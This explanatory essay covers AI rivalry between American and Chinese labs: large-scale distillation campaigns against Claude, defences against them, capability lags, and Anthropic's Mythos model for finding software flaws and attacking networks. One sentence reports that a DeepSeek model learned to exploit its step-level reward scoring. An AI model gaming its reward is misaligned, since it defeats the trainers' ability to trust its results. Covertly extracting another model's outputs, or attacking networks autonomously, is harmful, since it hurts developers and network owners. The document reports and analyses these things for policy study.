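
### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

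Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When a new Claude model came out, Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about Alibaba. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare, a national security publication. By September it had accused seven Chinese laboratories, and its figure for Alibaba had grown considerably. It reported the campaigns over different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare than totals.

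| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

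Anthropic can count these exchanges in its own records, but outsiders cannot check how it identified the companies behind them. It competes with those companies and has long supported limits on selling them chips, so it has reasons to emphasise the threat. Still, its figures make its complaint more specific than most corporate complaints, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity.

The figures measure the effort put into distillation better than the benefit gained from it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the central question. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth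 of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its own student models, so that campaign alone probably did not transform its models. The 12.1 million exchanges in July could have mattered much more.

ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This suggests the company thought distillation would save time, but it doesn't show how much.

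In a joint advisory published on 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. They said it made development significantly faster and cheaper, and that DeepSeek had used it for R1. Just Security, an online journal, likewise argues that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. If they are right, R1's low cost was weaker evidence of DeepSeek's own methods than it seemed when the model came out.

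China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry described distillation as a "neutral" technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li also complain that the agencies' advisory provided no evidence. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that, after the June accusation, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

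Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate technique. Its complaint is about unauthorised access, which that part of the reply does not address. But a government trying to judge how long an American lead will last has little reason to care whether the copying was legal.

### American countermeasures

The agencies recommended defences to American AI companies. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data available to distillers by around 90% to 99%. The company now protects Claude's reasoning more strictly, blocks attempts to extract it and bans accounts faster. Anthropic reportedly gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who were paying for trillions of tokens.

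Even a large reduction may leave distillers enough to learn from. A cut of 90% to 99% in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave between 1.5 million and 15 million, still more than the 800,000 examples in the DeepSeek study. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's figure concerns the reasoning that distillers extract, and a long programming task may take many exchanges. Distillers can also turn to another company's model if its defences are weaker, so Anthropic has urged other developers to adopt similar measures.

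The American government also tightened its limits on computing on 19 November, when it began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using such data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them.

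### How far behind the copiers are

Estimates of the capability lag, the time between one developer reaching a level of ability and a rival reaching it, depend on which models and abilities analysts compare. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index and compares when American and Chinese models reached similar scores. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute bases its estimate on tests of how well models can attack computer systems.

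| Comparison | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI's index |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI's index |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones in cyberattacks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI's tests of offensive tasks |

The lag in cyberattacks had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But the four-month lag that Edwards and Emberson found was slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025, so the trend depends on the measure. Four months was also a substantial gap in ability, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

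Analysts can get different lags from the same scores. Suppose an American company releases a model that scores 100 in January and another that scores 120 in July, and a Chinese company releases one that scores 110 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind the January model, which it beats, but two months behind the July model, which it does not match. A straight line between the American scores reaches 110 in April, which gives a lag of five months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit lines because the first method overestimates the lag and the second underestimates it.

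Percentages can make the difference look even smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures cannot be converted directly into months, because a few percentage points might represent weeks of progress on an easy test and a year on a hard one.

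Estimates of how far rivals lag also depend on the choice of tests. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, estimated in May that Chinese models were about eight months behind, partly using tests that it keeps private. A commenter in the forum discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggested that DeepSeek's model may have been tuned to do well on public tests, or that the American government may have favoured American models on tests that nobody else can run. Private tests are kept out of training data, but outsiders have to trust the tester.

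Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached an American model's level on one index within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On another index, it was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. These comparisons leave out models that developers have not released or allowed outsiders to test, so the leading companies are probably further ahead than they appear.

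### Two refutations in one month

Rivals can also reach the same ability without copying each other. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but their running times still grew exponentially with n, and the hypothesis was that this was unavoidable.

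OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, according to The New York Times's *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts that the release included a machine-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation that month. Its paper, *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

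If that date is correct, Claude found the algorithm ten days before OpenAI published anything Anthropic could have copied. OpenAI could not have distilled the Claude model either, because it was internal to Anthropic. Someone might have leaked the idea from one company to the other, but there is no public evidence of that. More likely, both companies had systems of similar ability and tried them on the same famous problem.

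Outsiders cannot tell who was first, because the date of Claude's discovery comes from Anthropic, and OpenAI may have had its proof for some time before releasing it. But a government that saw only OpenAI's announcement could easily have concluded that OpenAI was well ahead, even though a competitor already had the central idea. The two companies may still differ greatly in other abilities.

### What a short lag changes

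Imitation shortens the advantage that a demonstration implies, though it does not make the demonstrated ability less real. An observer might be 99% sure that a system worked as shown but think a rival has a 75% chance of matching it within a year. That observer should see only about a 25% chance that the developer will still be the only one with the ability a year later. Stronger evidence that the system worked could hardly raise that figure.

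The first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, came just over four years after the first American one in July 1945. That gap is about 7 to 12 times as long as the four to seven months that AISI estimated for cyberattacks. Soviet scientists were also copying, as spies had given them the American design and their first bomb followed it closely, but they still needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium. A company that already has enough chips can copy a model without producing any such material.

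The practical American advantage also lasted longer than four years, because the Soviet Union had few bombs at first. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its computers allow, so it may take much less time to go from matching an ability to using it widely.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended in 1949, but an AI company can stay ahead indefinitely by producing a better model each time a rival catches up with the last one. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap between American and Chinese models if American companies slowed down. They distinguish Chinese capabilities that come from China's own computing, talent and data from those that come from the United States, including through distillation. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would also slow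 down if most of their progress came from distillation, but they could catch up and overtake if most of it came from Chinese research.

The value of a few months' lead depends on the capability. It might be long enough to find and fix flaws in important software before a rival can exploit them, but it would be a poor basis for military plans that take ten years to carry out.

### Scarce chips and withheld models

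Anthropic argues that limits on chips also hold back copiers, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The $14 training run suggests that the final step can be extremely cheap. But a copier first needs a strong starting model, and then usually wants to improve the student through its own reinforcement learning and serve it to millions of users. Those stages need far more computing power.

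Chinese companies seem to expect the new limits to slow them down. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Even a nine-month gap would be less than a fifth of the time between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests.

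A shortage of chips limits how widely an imitator can use an ability more than whether it can acquire that ability. A country with a tenth of its rival's computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies of an equally demanding model. That would be a serious handicap if it wanted millions of AI workers, but a much smaller one if it needed to find a single flaw in a rival's software.

A developer can also withhold its best model from the public, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Distillation requires a model's outputs, so withholding the model should prevent direct distillation unless someone with access leaks them. Rivals can still learn from the models a company sells, and some of those gains carry over to abilities the company hoped to keep to itself.

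Withholding Mythos 5 did not preserve Anthropic's lead for long. AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, performed about as well on three simulated computer networks as Mythos 5 had in June, although neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot apparently did this without distilling Mythos 5. It may have learned from Anthropic's public models, made its own advances, or both. Withholding a model also stops the public from testing it, so rivals have weaker evidence that its developer is ahead.

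## What a demonstration teaches rivals about methods

A company can learn something useful from a competitor's announcement even if it never gets to use the competitor's model. It may learn up to three things:

- that something is possible
- which approach works
- the details needed to repeat it

The value of each depends on what the company already believed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can think of ten ways to build a new kind of AI system, each costing $10 million to test, and sees a 20% chance that one of the ten works. If it tries them one at a time until one succeeds, it will spend $91 million on average and usually find nothing that works, so each success costs about $455 million on average. If a competitor's demonstration convinces it that one of the ten does work, the expected cost falls to $55 million. If it also learns which one, the cost falls to $10 million. Knowing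 the details could reduce the cost further by helping the company avoid mistakes.

In this example, learning that the system works is worth far more to the company than anything else the competitor could reveal. But if the company had already been 90% sure that one approach would work, it would have expected to spend about $66 million per success, so the demonstration would save it only about $11 million.

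### What OpenAI revealed about o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a school mathematics competition with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o. DeepSeek later used the same competition to test R1.

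The announcement showed that a large improvement in reasoning was possible and revealed much about the method. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning. Two charts showed accuracy rising smoothly, one as OpenAI used more computing power for this training and the other as the model spent longer on each problem. A competitor could infer that the extra training and the extra time were both worth paying for.

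OpenAI withheld most of the details, including how it scored the model's attempts and which problems it trained on. It also hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

Outsiders had to guess at the rest. In *Scaling of Search and Learning*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) started from OpenAI's statement about reinforcement learning and proposed a plan for reproducing o1. Search, in which a model explores many possible solutions, was central to the plan. DeepSeek tried one well-known form of search, Monte Carlo tree search, but could not get it to keep improving a model during training. A rival that relied on informed guesses could therefore waste a lot of time.

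### How DeepSeek built a similar model

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. The preview showed the same pattern OpenAI had charted. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that its accuracy on the competition problems rose from 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens to 66.7% with more than 100,000. The full R1 model followed in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement. It slightly beat OpenAI's December version of o1, which scored 79.2%.

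Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek explained its method. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes an experimental model called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by repeating four steps:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, and have it write a group of answers.
2. Score each answer, mainly by whether it is correct.
3. Compare each score with the rest of the group.
4. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write the better answers and less likely to write the worse ones.

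The comparison in the third step uses the formula

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets 4 of 16 answers right. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the scores do not differ and the model learns nothing from that problem. A developer therefore needs problems that its model sometimes solves.

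DeepSeek did not show R1-Zero any examples of good reasoning during this training, but the model's score on the competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek first trained it on several thousand clearer examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on examples.

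The paper also reported failures, which could save a competitor a good deal of money. Reinforcement learning did not help DeepSeek's models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and it produced substantial gains only in larger ones. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps of the reasoning, but found it hard to tell whether a step was correct, and the model learned to exploit the scoring.

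DeepSeek let anyone download R1 but did not publish the training data. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. It quotes Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, as saying that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Meta reportedly set up teams to study and imitate R1, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models*.

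### How much the announcement helped

OpenAI's announcement influenced what other researchers worked on. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) describes a project started in response, though the team did not expect to match o1 with so little information available. By November, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) was comparing seven attempts to reproduce o1, including DeepSeek's preview and a model from Moonshot. The original version of DeepSeek's paper credits OpenAI as the first to improve a model's answers by lengthening its reasoning.

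But DeepSeek already had much of what it needed. It had published its method of comparing answers within a group in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's announcement. Other researchers had been training models on successful reasoning that the models themselves produced since 2022.

DeepSeek might also have copied o1's answers, as American agencies later alleged. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its Nature paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers from OpenAI models. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested that DeepSeek had not needed them.

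DeepSeek also tried its method on a small mathematical model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The model scored 22.3% on the competition, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own version, which had ordinary training. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach reasoning without any text from o1. It does not show that DeepSeek would have tried the method so soon or on such a large scale if OpenAI had kept quiet about o1.

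DeepSeek probably didn't start from nothing in September, since it had a working preview about ten weeks later. More likely, OpenAI's announcement persuaded it to put more people and computing into an approach it was already exploring. That may have saved it some months, but there is no public evidence for a reliable estimate.

### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

The United States gave away a great deal about its methods in 1945. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August proved that an atomic bomb was possible. Six days later, the government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It explained that uranium-235 and plutonium could fuel a bomb, and described several ways of producing them. It left out much of the engineering and did not mention implosion, the technique of compressing plutonium with conventional explosives. A Russian translation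 appeared in early 1946 and helped Soviet leaders check what their spies had told them.

The Smyth Report probably revealed more to rivals about the approach than OpenAI's short announcement did, yet the Soviet Union still needed four years to test a bomb. Britain took even longer, until October 1952, although it knew many of the details as well as the approach because British scientists had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos. Both countries first had to make their own plutonium.

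An American experiment in the 1960s also suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. Within three years, they had a design that experts thought would work. But they did not have to make the plutonium for it.

A nuclear test can also reveal clues to a weapon's design. Debris from the American hydrogen device of 1952 contained two previously unknown elements, einsteinium and fermium, which formed because some uranium nuclei absorbed at least 15 neutrons almost at once. A skilled foreign chemist could have inferred that the device produced an extraordinarily intense burst of neutrons, which was a clue to how strongly it compressed its fuel. The United States initially kept the discovery secret. Soviet scientists collected snow, hoping to find such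 debris, but the physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled that a chemist absent-mindedly poured their sample down the drain.

A well-equipped rival can therefore use what it learns from an AI demonstration much sooner than what it learns from a nuclear test, though the demonstration doesn't necessarily reveal more about methods. DeepSeek already had chips and a strong base model when OpenAI announced o1, while the Soviet Union had almost no plutonium when it read the Smyth Report. DeepSeek's failures with its smaller models suggest that a country without a strong base model would have gained much less from o1.

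### When states reveal secret capabilities

Governments have long had to decide whether impressing a rival is worth the risk of revealing a secret. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) examines this choice for "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working if the adversary finds out about them. For example, an adversary that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its software could fix the flaw.

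The two main variables in their theory are uniqueness, meaning whether the state has other ways of doing the same job, and how well the adversary could respond. Long explains how the two combine in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast from International Security, the journal that published the theory.

| | Adversary could respond easily | Adversary would struggle to respond |
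|---|---|---|
| State has no other way to do the job | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| State has other ways to do the job | Depends on the case | Reveal |

Long thinks revealing a capability is most useful during a prolonged peacetime competition, when doing so can influence what the rival builds. In a war, a state would use the capability instead. In a crisis, the adversary might back down, fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later.

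The main evidence for the theory comes from the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s, this tracking gave the United States warning of a major war that it could hardly get any other way. American officials expected that the Soviet Union could counter the tracking fairly easily, for instance by making its submarines quieter, so they kept it secret. A spy ring led by John Walker, who worked for the US Navy, told the Soviet Union about it. Soviet designers developed longer-range missiles, which let the submarines stay close to home, where Soviet forces could protect them. The United States took years to regain some of its ability to track them.

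By the 1980s, American officials were talking much more openly about tracking submarines, even in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviet Union would find it very hard to build quieter submarines. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a "mountain" of American military and industrial strength too high to climb.

This history fits the theory, but it covers only one rivalry, and other things changed between the two periods. As Long tells it, the officials became more open because they expected a weaker Soviet response, so the case is better evidence for the effect of the expected response than for the effect of uniqueness. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also notes that the Soviet navy had long preferred defence. It might have moved its submarines closer to home once it had longer-range missiles, even without the spies.

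### Copying and countermeasures

In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), David Allison, Stephen Herzog and colleagues responded to the theory with a concern about diffusion, the spread of a technology from one state to others. A rival that learns about a capability may build its own as well as defend itself, and neither of the theory's variables measures how easily it could build one.

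A countermeasure makes a capability less useful to the state that has it. For example, the United States could no longer track Soviet submarines as well once the Soviet Union moved them closer to home. Copying leaves the capability intact but ends that state's monopoly. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's o1 could still solve as many problems as before, but OpenAI's customers had an alternative.

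A developer whose AI system finds software flaws is exposed to both kinds of loss. If it publishes a flaw to prove that the system works, the software's owner can fix it, and the flaw soon becomes useless for an attack. The system can still find other flaws, but competitors now know that AI can do this and may build similar systems.

A rival may be able to copy a capability faster than it can defend against it. Suppose a government has several systems that can break into a rival's old power-station software, and expects the rival to take five years to replace that software. Green and Long's two variables would favour revealing one of the systems. But if the rival's AI companies could build a similar system in six months, the government might soon face the same threat to its own power stations, which would be a good reason to keep its own system secret.

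### Convincing a rival without helping it

A state or company that wants to convince a rival of its capabilities often has to reveal something that would help the rival. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, explain why governments cannot easily avoid this. If a government says it can find an adversary's submarines but offers no proof, the adversary probably won't believe it. If the government proves the claim, the adversary may work out how to hide them.

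AI developers can also reveal their methods to rivals when they publish evidence of a system's capabilities, which is why Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's published report. Arms control can involve a similar trade-off. *Dual Use Deception* argues that when a technology's military and civilian uses are closely connected, a state that proves it is keeping an agreement may expose other capabilities to spies.

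One way around the problem is to show what a system can do and hide how it does it. Holmes recommends this for weapons. According to Green and Long's 2017 article, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked, but fed it false information about how. In 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. This is only modest evidence that the deception worked, since countering stealth was difficult anyway.

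A machine-checked proof can do something similar for AI without any deception. Anyone could use the code for the Riemann proof to confirm that the theorem was true, but the code revealed little about how Anthropic had trained Claude. It also didn't show how much of the work Claude had done, and a test that settled this might teach competitors more.

How much a developer needs to reveal depends on how sure it wants the rival to be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a new system works as claimed.

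| What the developer offers | Likelihood ratio | Rival's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A statement | 1.5 | 27% |
| A test on problems the rival chose | 20 | 83% |
| The same test, plus the full method | 200 | 98% |

A developer can remove most of a rival's doubt by running a test, without explaining how it built the system. Publishing the method would remove most of the remaining doubt, but it would also give the rival the details it needs to build the system itself. Even if the test reveals nothing about the method, a convinced rival learns that such a system is possible, which the developer cannot hide because the test is meant to prove it.

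## Whether AI demonstrations deter

A demonstration can help deter a rival, which means keeping it from acting by making it expect more harm than gain. But proof that a system works is only part of the reason a rival needs to hold back. The clearest case so far is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but declined to release. Chinese observers mostly believed Anthropic's claims about the model, but there is no public sign that China gave up any plan because of it.

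### What a rival has to believe

In the simplest version, a rival holds back if

belief in the capability × expected harm > gain from acting

If the harm would be 100 and the gain 60, the rival has to be more than 60% sure that the capability is real to be deterred. The government in the opening example that saw weak evidence was 43% sure, so it would expect a harm of 43 and go ahead. With the strong evidence, it would have been 99.6% sure and held back.

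The more harm a rival expects, the less sure it needs to be. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, a belief of just over 6% would be enough. Outsiders take Israel's deterrent seriously even though Israel has never openly tested a weapon, perhaps partly because a government that might lose a city does not need proof.

Belief in the capability is not sufficient, though. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, takes a fuller list of requirements from the strategist Thomas Schelling. The sender has to state the threat clearly and threaten something the rival values. It also has to convince the rival that it would carry out the threat, and that the rival will escape punishment if it complies. A better formula therefore counts only the harm that the rival would bring on itself by acting:

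expected extra harm = belief in the capability × (chance of use if the rival acts − chance of use if it holds back) × harm

The table applies this to four invented cases, in each of which the rival would gain 60 by acting.

| Case | Belief in the capability | Extra chance of use if the rival acts | Harm | Expected extra harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI demonstration, certain retaliation | 43% | 100% | 100 | 43 | Rival acts |
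| Convincing AI demonstration, doubtful retaliation | 99% | 50% | 100 | 49.5 | Rival acts |
| Convincing AI demonstration, no threat | 99% | 0% | 100 | 0 | Rival acts |
| Nuclear test, retaliation unlikely | 99.6% | 10% | 1,000 | 99.6 | Rival holds back |

A developer could fix the first case with better evidence about the system. Even perfect evidence would make almost no difference in the second, where the rival doubts the will to use the system, or in the third, where the rival sees no link between its own behaviour and the harm.

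The harm a state threatens with AI is also hard to specify. Lonergan compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that improves many other things, so a state that says it has powerful AI has not told a rival what it might lose. The history of cyberattacks suggests that narrow threats would work better than broad ones. According to Lonergan, great powers have struggled to deter hostile hacking in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks in particular situations.

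### What Anthropic showed in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wrote that the model had found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

Anthropic described only a few of the flaws in public. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and another for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. A third example involved Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. Their maintainers had already fixed the flaws in all three examples.

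For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed. A hash therefore proves that the company had written something by April, but not that the flaw it described was real. A developer that had found no flaw could publish an equally convincing hash, and outsiders could tell the difference only when the details came out. Anthropic followed the software industry's usual practice of waiting to publish the details until 90 days after discovering a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available.

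Better evidence came from outside the company. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, or about 20 hours of work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

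If failed attempts have no consequences for an attacker, a 30% success rate gives slightly better than even odds of success within two attempts. In a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, based on industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

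Companies that used Mythos also reported results. Mozilla found more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser with the model's help, according to the German technology publication it-daily. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. Whether Mythos is better than other models matters less for deterrence than it would for a customer choosing between products, because a flaw does the same damage whichever model finds it. But if other models are just as good, a rival may already have one.

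Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before others had similar models. Anthropic expected AI to favour defenders in the long run, but thought attackers might benefit first if developers released such models carelessly. None of the named partners was a Chinese company.

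### How Chinese observers read it

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of early reactions from Chinese media and analysts, describes rather grudging respect for the model. Few people openly doubted its abilities, even though Anthropic is unpopular with Chinese nationalists. Claude is nicknamed "anti-China AI" because Anthropic supports limits on chip exports, although many Chinese programmers use it. An anonymous security researcher told one Chinese outlet that, if everything in Anthropic's technical report was true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river, a remark the researcher later called hyperbole. The more serious worry was that people with little skill would soon be able to carry out attacks that used to take experts months.

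Some observers accepted Mythos's abilities but questioned Anthropic's motive for announcing them. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, remarked that collecting protection money is profitable, just like selling access to a model, and imagined Anthropic ranking customers by how much they paid and how closely they shared its values. Another commentator saw the announcement as a way to justify higher prices before Anthropic went public. Protection is worth more if the danger is real, so a reader could believe everything Anthropic said about Mythos and still see the announcement as a sales pitch rather than a warning to China.

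Others focused mainly on China's own networks. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies rely on many of the same programs in which Mythos had found flaws. Glasswing members could learn about these flaws early, while Chinese companies would have to find and fix them on their own. Chinese users can install fixes for open-source software once they are public, but would remain exposed until then. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) called the arrangement an "exclusive AI club" and concluded that China urgently needed advanced technology under its own control. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked research institute.

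China's government was already worried about American use of AI in cyber operations. In early March, a month before the announcement, it protested at reports that the US Department of War was exploring partnerships with AI companies to scan Chinese power facilities automatically (Zhao, 2026, *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms*). A Chinese official who connected those reports with Mythos could reasonably fear an attack, but would have no reason to think China could prevent it by holding back. In the second formula, the chance of use would be about the same whether or not China held back.

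One of the most explicit nuclear comparisons came from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security firm 360, which sells AI security products. In June, he presented two AI tools at a conference in Beijing, one for finding flaws and one for defence. According to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, he called Mythos's abilities the "cyber-nuclear weapons of the AI era". He argued that nuclear war had never happened because both sides had the bomb, so China needed an equivalent deterrent. Quartz (2026) quotes him as saying that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others".

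Zhou also gave a reason for taking Mythos seriously that did not depend on Anthropic's word. The American government had restricted exports of Fable 5, which Zhou described as a weakened civilian version of Mythos, and he took this as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly. Resilience Media (2026) also reports that he tied the strategic advantage to export restrictions. A company gains from exaggerating its product, but a government that blocks exports reduces its own companies' revenue. The restrictions were fairly good evidence that American officials believed in the capability, though the officials could have been wrong.

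The quality of 360's own tools is much less certain. Zhou put the gap between the best Chinese and Western models at 20% to 30%, and said that 360 made up for it by combining several models with its security expertise. According to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* (2026), 360 claimed to have found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese government had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The Decoder points out that nobody had tested the tools independently. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026) notes that the speech was a pitch for 360's own tools, so Zhou had a commercial reason to make the American model sound frightening.

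Mythos did not prompt 360 to start this work either. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the company had announced AI tools for finding flaws earlier in the year. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* describes the company's claim to have found about 1,000 flaws with AI, some of them at a Chinese hacking contest. Zhou said in 2018 that whoever mastered automated flaw-finding would have the advantage in both attack and defence. Mythos gave him a famous competitor to compare his product with, but he probably would have built something similar anyway.

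### Whether Mythos was a "nuclear moment"

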